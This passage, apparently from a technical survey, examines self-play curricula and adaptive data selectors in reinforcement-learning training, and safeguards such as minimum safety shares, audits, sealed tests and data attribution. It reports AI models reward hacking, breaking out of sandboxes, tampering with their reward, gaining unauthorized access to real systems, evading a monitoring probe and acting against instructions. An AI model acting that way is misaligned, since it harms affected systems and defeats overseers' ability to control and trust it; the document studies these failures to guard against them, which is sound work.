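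To test whether invalid questions cause harm, Li and colleagues trained one copy of a model on 1,273 questions, 507 of them invalid, and another on the same set after a stronger model had repaired the invalid ones. Training on the unrepaired set raised the score only from 46.2 to 46.5, while training on the repaired set raised it to 49.9. Some of the difference may come from better writing by the stronger model, but the researchers had asked it to keep each question's subject and change its difficulty as little as possible.

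### Variety that exists only in the wording

R-Zero's questions also became more alike. Between the first and fifth rounds, the share of training questions belonging to the five most common types rose from 17% to 69%. R-Zero's repetition penalty was meant to prevent this, but it groups questions by shared wording, and the largest type in one sample was spread over 22 groups. Each question's penalty equals its group's share of the batch. If a type fills 22% of a batch, each of its questions should receive a penalty of 0.22, but the penalty is only 0.01 if the type is split evenly into 22 groups. The Challenger can therefore avoid most of the penalty by rephrasing the same problem.

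*Absolute Zero* shows a related loss of variety in the model's text. Chae and colleagues measured the model's *entropy*, which is high when it spreads probability over many possible next words and low when it concentrates on a few. Entropy fell during training, but less when they stopped updating the proposer role. The trained model did better than the original when each had a few attempts at a problem. With many attempts, the original did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant. Much of the gain may therefore come from more reliably finding solutions that the original model could already find.

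*R-Diverse* (2026) calls the problem in R-Zero a "diversity illusion". It finds that some questions are only superficial rewordings of others, and that the Challenger cycles back to old questions in later rounds even though each batch looks varied. To fix this, it keeps a memory of earlier questions across rounds and compares questions by the skills they require.

### Remedies for self-written curricula

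Li and colleagues address both invalid and repetitive questions in R-Quest. Before self-play, they train the solver on examples labelled by a stronger model, so that it learns to answer valid questions and reject invalid ones. During self-play, the question-writer gets a negative reward if more than half of the solver's responses reject its question. A frozen copy of the original model also compares each question with eight others from the batch, and a single match in type reduces the reward to zero. A question has a 43% chance of passing this check if 10% of the batch shares its type, and a 6% chance if 30% does.

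| Measurement | R-Zero | R-Quest |
|---|---|---|
| Valid questions in round 1 | 76.5% | 88.0% |
| Valid questions in round 10 | 49.0% | at least 94.5% |
| Correct labels on valid questions in round 10 | 2.1% | 54.7% |
| Share of the five most common types in round 5 | 69% | 24% |
| Maths average after round 10 (46.2 before training) | 34.6 | 51.9 |

Performance eventually collapsed without the validity check. Without the novelty check, it declined slightly but stayed above the original model's level. Comparing each question with 16 others instead of eight reduced repetition further but lowered the maths scores, perhaps because it blocked harder versions of useful problems.

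R-Quest's solver still makes errors when judging whether questions are valid. In a test on 297 held-out questions after the tenth round, it rejected 86% of the invalid ones, but the reported balanced accuracy of 73% implies that it also rejected about 40% of the valid ones. The actual system takes a majority vote over nine responses, which may reduce these errors. But if the solver tends to reject a particular kind of valid question, the question-writer will learn to avoid that kind, and the share of valid questions won't show that it is missing.

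Other systems rely on checks outside the two models. In *Propose, Solve, Verify* (2025), the proposer writes a formal specification of what a program must do for every permitted input, and a formal verifier checks the solver's program against it. This prevents programs from passing merely because a few unit tests missed an error. A specification can still describe a useless task, so the proposer's choices matter even with a perfect verifier. *Survive or Collapse* (2026) therefore treats the decision to admit a task to the training pool as a *data gate*, separate from the rewards of the proposer and solver.

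The proposer's reward can also depend on more than difficulty. *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026) multiplies scores for a task's validity, the correctness of its code and how informative its structure is for the solver, so an invalid task gets no reward, however hard it is. Replacing this reward with a yes-or-no version made performance worse. *CompassPlay* (2026) instead rewards the proposer for where a task moves the solver, which is closer to ACTOR-CURATOR's approach.

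Not every self-written curriculum declines as quickly as R-Zero's. *MM-Zero* (2026), which trains models on images and text without outside data, extended training from three rounds to five, and average accuracy was still rising at the end. But R-Zero's worst losses in the ten-round comparison came after the fifth round, so five rounds are too few to rule out a later decline.

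## Safeguards on the selector and how to test them

The simplest way to stop a selector from distorting training is to limit how far it can move the data mix, but a single limit on the whole mix can miss the most important change.

### A small drift that removes most of the safety tasks

Suppose a base mix has 80% coding tasks, 15% chat and 5% safety tasks. A selector that favours coding gradually changes this to 93%, 6.8% and 0.2%. A common measure of the distance between two mixes is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

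KL(new, base) = Σ new share × ln(new share / base share)

Coding contributes 0.140, chat −0.054 and safety −0.006, so the total is about 0.08 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). A developer might accept such a small divergence, even though the safety share has fallen 25-fold. The formula multiplies each logarithm by the new share, so a category that has almost disappeared has little effect on the total. Removing the safety tasks entirely and scaling up the rest in proportion would give only 0.05 nats.

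Swapping the two mixes in the formula gives KL(base, new), which is 0.16 here. This version grows without limit as a category disappears, so it makes a better alarm. It doesn't show which category has shrunk, so developers also need to check each share.

One fix is to draw 20% of every batch from the base mix and let the selector choose the rest. Another is to set a minimum share for the safety category. The last column of the table gives the largest importance weight across categories, where a category's weight is its base share divided by its new share.

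| Mix | Coding | Chat | Safety | Largest importance weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base mix | 80% | 15% | 5% | 1 |
| After the drift | 93% | 6.8% | 0.2% | 25 |
| Drifted mix with 20% base mix | 90.4% | 8.4% | 1.2% | 4.3 |
| Drifted mix with a 2.5% minimum for safety | 90.9% | 6.6% | 2.5% | 2.3 |

Drawing 20% of each batch from the base mix guarantees every task at least a fifth of its base frequency, so no importance weight can exceed 1/0.2 = 5. But safety tasks still come up less than a quarter as often as they did originally. Raising their share to 2.5% by mixing alone would require drawing 48% of each batch from the base mix, while setting a minimum for the safety category takes only 2.3 percentage points from the other two categories. Mixing is still useful because it also protects tasks that nobody thought to put in a category of their own.

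The table below sets these limits beside the other main safeguards.

| Safeguard | What it prevents | Main cost | What supports it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum share per category | A category disappearing from training | Rollouts that give little gradient | Proof for the share; indirect experiments for the benefit |
| Cap on each task's weight | A few tasks dominating the mix | Less focus on the most useful tasks | Reasoning |
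| Re-testing dropped tasks | An unnoticed loss of skill | A few percent more rollouts | Experiments on forgetting |
| Separate scoring rollouts | Luck that looks like progress | Extra rollouts | Proof |
| Written list of permitted signals | Safety tests leaking into the selection | Less information for the selector | Reasoning and one laboratory's experience |
| Sealed safety tests | Overfitting to the tests | No early warning | Proof for chance errors only |

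### Minimum shares and caps

*From Reward Engineering to Data-Centric Reinforcement Learning* (Cui, Long and colleagues, 2026) uses minimum shares to train a vision-language model that can call tools such as text recognition. At least 40% of draws go to questions where a tool helps, 20% to questions where it does harm, 10% to questions where it makes little difference, and 5% to questions the model can rarely solve with or without it. The selector therefore controls only the remaining 25%.

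The balance between categories mattered. On a text-reading benchmark, tool use raised the finished model's accuracy by a net 4.4 points. When the researchers removed the questions where tools do harm from the training data, tool use lowered accuracy by 3.5 points. This experiment changed the starting proportions, so it is stronger evidence for keeping a balance than for any particular minimum.

The same minimum may not protect every category equally well. In continued pretraining, *Replay on Demand* found that a larger fixed share of old data reduced forgetting in every category, but forgetting remained worst in the categories where it was worst without old data. Developers may therefore need higher minimums for behaviours that models forget easily.

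They also have to decide where in the pipeline the minimum applies. Suppose 5% of the draws are safety tasks with a pass rate of 0.99, and a filter like *DAPO*'s then drops every group whose rollouts all pass or all fail. Only 7.7% of the safety groups remain. If 60% of the other groups remain, safety makes up just 0.7% of the groups that reach the update. This may be acceptable, since any decline in the safety pass rate would still be visible in the discarded rollouts, but a log of only the draws would not show the reduced share.

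Capping how often the selector can draw a task, relative to the task's base frequency, limits the opposite problem. In the earlier example of a wrong answer accepted on 10% of prompts, the error began to spread once the selector gave those prompts more than three times their usual weight. A cap of twice the base frequency would have prevented that. But if only 10% of the pool is at a useful difficulty, the same cap limits useful tasks to 20% of draws.

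*UI-Mate* adds rules about when the selector should leave the mix unchanged. An application domain counts as weak only if it has enough valid attempts and few environment errors, so that a crashing application isn't mistaken for a lack of skill. Each weak domain has a cap, and any draws the selector can't use go back to the base mix. *Prompt replay* (2026) similarly limits how much of a batch can come from its store of medium-difficulty prompts, and sets a waiting period before each prompt can be reused.

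### Auditing tasks before protecting them

A minimum share of training protects faulty tasks as well as good ones. If the verifier for a safety category has a loophole, the minimum guarantees that the model keeps practising the exploit. Developers therefore need to audit tasks before guaranteeing them a place in training.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes such an audit in unusual detail. By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing training environments faster than it could check them. In April it froze all changes to its production environments for about a month and rebuilt its review process. It flagged over 10% of the environments in the production mix for problems ranging from reward hacking to broken tasks, and required each repaired environment to pass review before returning to training. Human reviewers still sometimes dismissed correct automated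 flags as false positives, which left flawed environments in use for longer.

The 10% figure is the share of environments that are flawed, not their share of draws. If a selector drew each flawed environment twice as often as each of the others, the flawed ones would make up 18% of training. An audit should therefore include a sample weighted by how often the selector draws each task, as well as a uniform sample of the pool.

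To test the effects of flawed environments, Anthropic trained a model on 80 real ones it knew were hackable. In simulations, the model broke out of its sandbox, attacked other systems and tampered with its own reward. Fortune (2026) reports that after agents took real-world actions against instructions, both OpenAI and Anthropic named their training environments as a source of the problem.

*UI-Mate* describes a practical check for verifiers. The developers change a correctly finished task into a plausible but wrong result, which the verifier should reject. They also construct a different correct result, which it should accept. The first probe tests for false positives and the second for false negatives.

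### Re-testing what the selector has dropped

Regularly testing a random sample of dropped tasks can catch a decline in performance on them with little extra compute. If each training step uses 256 rollouts, 50 steps use 12,800. Testing 50 dropped tasks every 50 steps, with eight attempts at each, adds 400 rollouts, or about 3%.

In the earlier example of a dropped safety task, the pass rate fell from 0.98 to 0.87 within 100 steps. If all 50 tasks declined like this and the attempts were independent, the standard error would be under 0.02, so the developers would notice the decline while practice could still reverse it. Safety tasks need their own sample because a random sample of all dropped tasks might contain only one or two.

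Attempting every prompt with the current model at every step would be more accurate but would take far more compute. *DARE* (2026) uses this as its reference method. Another method in the paper takes less compute and relies on older, stored rollouts.

Replaying old successes also reduced forgetting in four other combinations of model and subject that Shen and colleagues tested, two in maths and two in coding. But frequent revisits may make a model overfit to easy tasks. *AdaCuRL* suggests that this overfitting is why performance dropped substantially without the penalty for drifting from a reference model.

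### Separate rollouts for scoring

Drawing new rollouts after the update would remove the luck that can inflate ACTOR-CURATOR's estimates of progress. Those estimates would then be correct on average, as long as the new rollouts are independent of the old ones.

Scoring each task with as many new rollouts as training uses would double the compute needed for generation. Cui and colleagues use less compute by scoring whole categories every 100 steps. They compare attempts with and without a tool, and keep the extra rollouts out of the update. This adds 3.5% to 3.8% to the rollout compute. The scoring data is only partly separate from the training data, because the other half of each comparison comes from ordinary training rollouts.

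They also checked how often their procedure for sorting questions finds an effect that isn't there. When they compared two sets of attempts that both lacked tool output, the procedure labelled 2.3% of cases as helped or harmed by a tool, compared with 53% with real tool output. Developers could run a similar check on any selection score by calculating it where the true effect is zero.

### Permitted signals and sealed tests

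A written list of permitted signals might include pass rates, category labels, environment errors and how long ago each task was last drawn. It would leave out safety test results, monitor scores and anything that depends on them. The selector may choose less efficiently, but developers can say exactly which measurements influenced the mix.

Anthropic now requires rewards and environments to follow an agreed specification, after it traced its accidental training on chains of thought to several misconfigurations.

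Developers can test the barrier around sealed results by replacing the results with random numbers and rerunning the selector's calculations from the same logs. If the task weights change at all, information from the sealed results is reaching the selector.

This test checks only the software, so it would miss a team that sees a poor safety score and manually adjusts the selector in response. A separate team should therefore hold the sealed results until the run ends. Because sealed results can't warn anyone during training, developers can keep a second set of safety tests whose only permitted use is to stop the run. By the information bound, each yes-or-no decision passes at most 0.69 nats from those tests into training.

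A sealed test must also contain the right situations to be useful. Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release testing had not anticipated four incidents in which its models gained unauthorized access to real systems. The company had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that both gave mixed signals about whether the setting was real and had no solution within the permitted scope.

### Paired and replayed runs

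Detecting hidden pressure already requires a control run on the base mix. A third run can help to show how the selector causes that pressure. All three start from copies of the same model and use the same pool, reward and compute:

1. **Adaptive run.** The selector works as usual, and the system records every task's weight at every step.
2. **Base-mix run.** The system draws from the base mix throughout.
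3. **Replayed run.** The system uses the weights from the adaptive run but a fresh random seed, so the model gets different draws and produces different rollouts.

Comparing the adaptive run with the base-mix run gives the selector's total effect, which the replayed run separates into two parts. The model in the replayed run gets the same changing mix as the adaptive run's model but can't influence it, much like a learner under Krueger and colleagues' context swapping. Any difference between the replayed and base-mix runs therefore comes from the schedule of tasks, and any systematic difference between the adaptive and replayed runs comes from the selector's reactions to the adaptive run's model.

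Suppose the developers count how often the finished models exploit a verifier and average each figure over enough seeds. The table shows how they could interpret three clear patterns.

| Adaptive | Replayed | Base mix | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30% | 10% | The schedule of tasks |
| 30% | 10% | 10% | Feedback between the model and the selector |
| 30% | 30% | 30% | The pool, the reward or the learning algorithm |

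A fourth kind of run could use the average of the recorded weights at every step. This would separate the effect of the mix from the effect of its order. Shen and colleagues found that order alone can cause forgetting. If the system has a filter like *DAPO*'s, all the runs should use it. The developers should then record updates as well as rollouts, since the filter may discard more groups in one run than in another.

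Cui and colleagues made part of this comparison by training with their starting mix held fixed as well as with adaptive sampling. They measured accuracy, but a test for hidden pressure has to measure much more.

Testing with a fresh seed can reveal evasion that tests on the original seeds miss. Wong and colleagues built a probe from the outputs of three training runs and then used it to penalize reward hacking. When they repeated the same three runs with the probe in place, the model's internal representations did not shift. In seven runs with new seeds, the model evaded the probe, whose scores fell by an average of 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1. The probe still prevented hacking in both sets of runs.

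### Which behaviours to measure

Since a selector can raise training reward by choosing easier tasks, every finished model should take the same fixed tests:

- success on tasks drawn in the proportions of the base mix, including tasks the selector dropped;
- refusals of harmful requests and of harmless look-alikes;
- reward hacking where a loophole exists, both when an honest solution is possible and when it isn't;
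- sycophancy, response length and recurring verbal habits.

An overall alignment score can't replace these separate measurements. *Anthropic has some alignment problems*, a commentary on the experiment with 80 hackable environments, notes that the model's automated alignment grade improved slightly, from 4.34 to 4.20. But making tasks impossible raised its hacking rate from 37% to 97%.

### How many seeds

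The number of runs depends on how much the results vary between seeds. Nautiyal (2026), in *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, trained a small model to answer a nonsense word with a made-up token. Three runs with identical settings produced models that did this on 100%, 40% and 70% of 20 test prompts. The standard deviation σ is 0.3. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference d at the usual 5% significance level, the approximate number of runs of each kind is:

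n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / d²

To detect a 30-percentage-point difference, developers would need 16 runs of each kind, or 48 for the three-way comparison. Detecting a 15-point difference would take 63 of each. With ten seeds per setting, the number Wong and colleagues used, developers could reliably detect only differences of about 38 points or more.

Adding test prompts would hardly help, because most of the variation comes from the training runs. Eliminating the chance error from using only 20 prompts would save just one or two runs of each kind. Three runs also give a poor estimate of σ. If the true σ were 0.15, about five runs of each kind would be enough to detect a 30-point difference, so a larger pilot could save at least as many runs as it adds.

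Testing many behaviours makes false alarms more likely. With ten independent measures, there is a 40% chance that at least one crosses the 5% threshold by luck. Lowering the threshold to 0.5% brings that chance down to about 5%, but the test then needs 27 runs of each kind instead of 16. Few developers could afford that many runs of a frontier model. They could run the full comparison on small models and then look for large effects in a single set of runs at full scale, although a selector may affect a larger model differently.

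### What to log

When an unexpected trait appears, developers need to be able to reconstruct what changed in the mix beforehand. A useful log contains:

- every signal the selector used, and each task's weight before and after minimum shares and caps;
- each category's share of the draws and of the groups that survive filtering;
- the full text of the rollouts, with each part of the reward recorded separately;
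- the version of each task and verifier, and the reason for every dropped rollout;
- random seeds and regular checkpoints of the model and selector.

Full text is expensive to store but hard to replace. Nautiyal's logs contained only hashes, short codes that can't be turned back into text, so part of the analysis had to use newly generated responses. OpenAI also needed the text of the outputs for the comparison that led it to the source of the goblin habit.

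Checkpoints let developers undo harmful training by returning to an earlier version of the model. In February 2026, Anthropic noticed that a model in training was writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments, even on tasks that didn't mention one. The habit had spread from environments whose prompts did include a reviewer. Anthropic discarded three days of training, changed the environments and resumed from a checkpoint from before the habit appeared.

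A log can show that a trait appeared soon after a change in the mix, but the timing may be a coincidence. To check, developers can restart from an earlier checkpoint and train with and without the change, using several seeds. Nautiyal reports a similar experiment from an earlier setup in which some rollouts earned a bonus for the made-up token. Retraining without those rollouts lowered the rate of the behaviour by 35, 15 and 30 percentage points in three runs. Removing the same number of randomly chosen rollouts had no effect.

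### Tracing a trait without retraining

*Data attribution* methods try to identify the training examples that caused a behaviour without retraining the model, often by comparing gradients. Nautiyal tested several of these methods on the made-up token. The methods picked out the responsible rollouts over four times as often as chance, but so did a control that ranked training steps only by gradient size and ignored the behaviour. The bonus had created groups with mixed rewards, and in GRPO those are the groups that produce a gradient. Among steps that had a gradient, no method did noticeably better than chance.

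An adaptive selector could make this problem worse, because many selectors choose tasks with mixed rewards more often. An attribution method might then attribute the trait to those tasks whether or not they caused it. Nautiyal recommends comparing every method with the gradient-size control and repeating the analysis with several seeds and sets of generated responses.

Influence over many steps is also hard to estimate. A training example changes the model's weights, and the changed model then generates different data for later training. The estimator in *RL-IF* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) follows both effects across training rounds. On two simulated robots, its scores had a correlation of about 0.2 with the results of retraining without parts of the data, compared with 0.06 and 0.14 for a simpler method. Including the effect on later data made almost no difference, but those experiments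 had no task selector, which would give an example another way to influence that data.

Results from other kinds of training are mixed. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* studied a model that began to comply with some harmful requests during DPO. Probes identified data responsible for the change, and retraining without those data significantly reduced the behaviour. But *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* found that standard attribution methods did no better than random filtering for most behaviours. In one case, fewer than 0.2% of the documents contained the key words of the phrase "Your feelings are valid", but removing the 10% of documents that the methods selected didn't make the model use the phrase less.

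The difference may depend on how concentrated the cause is. In a test from the second study, where harmful examples had been mixed into benign data, attribution did work, and a language model judge worked best. *Where do LLM values come from* mentions another success, in which Anthropic found that certain datasets had caused Claude to hallucinate details from fictional stories about misaligned AI. A trait that arises from a gradual change in the whole mix may have no such identifiable source.

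Attribution can also become a selector. *Learning from the Right Rollouts* (2026) uses attribution scores during training to filter out rollouts with suspect reasoning. Such a filter needs the same control runs as any other selector.

In one of the four incidents, a model kept dismissing evidence that it was on the real internet. Anthropic searched its models and training data for the origin of this biased reasoning and found no single cause. Some training transcripts contained such reasoning, but it did not become more common during training. Adding more alignment environments to reinforcement learning nevertheless reduced the behaviour on a held-out test.
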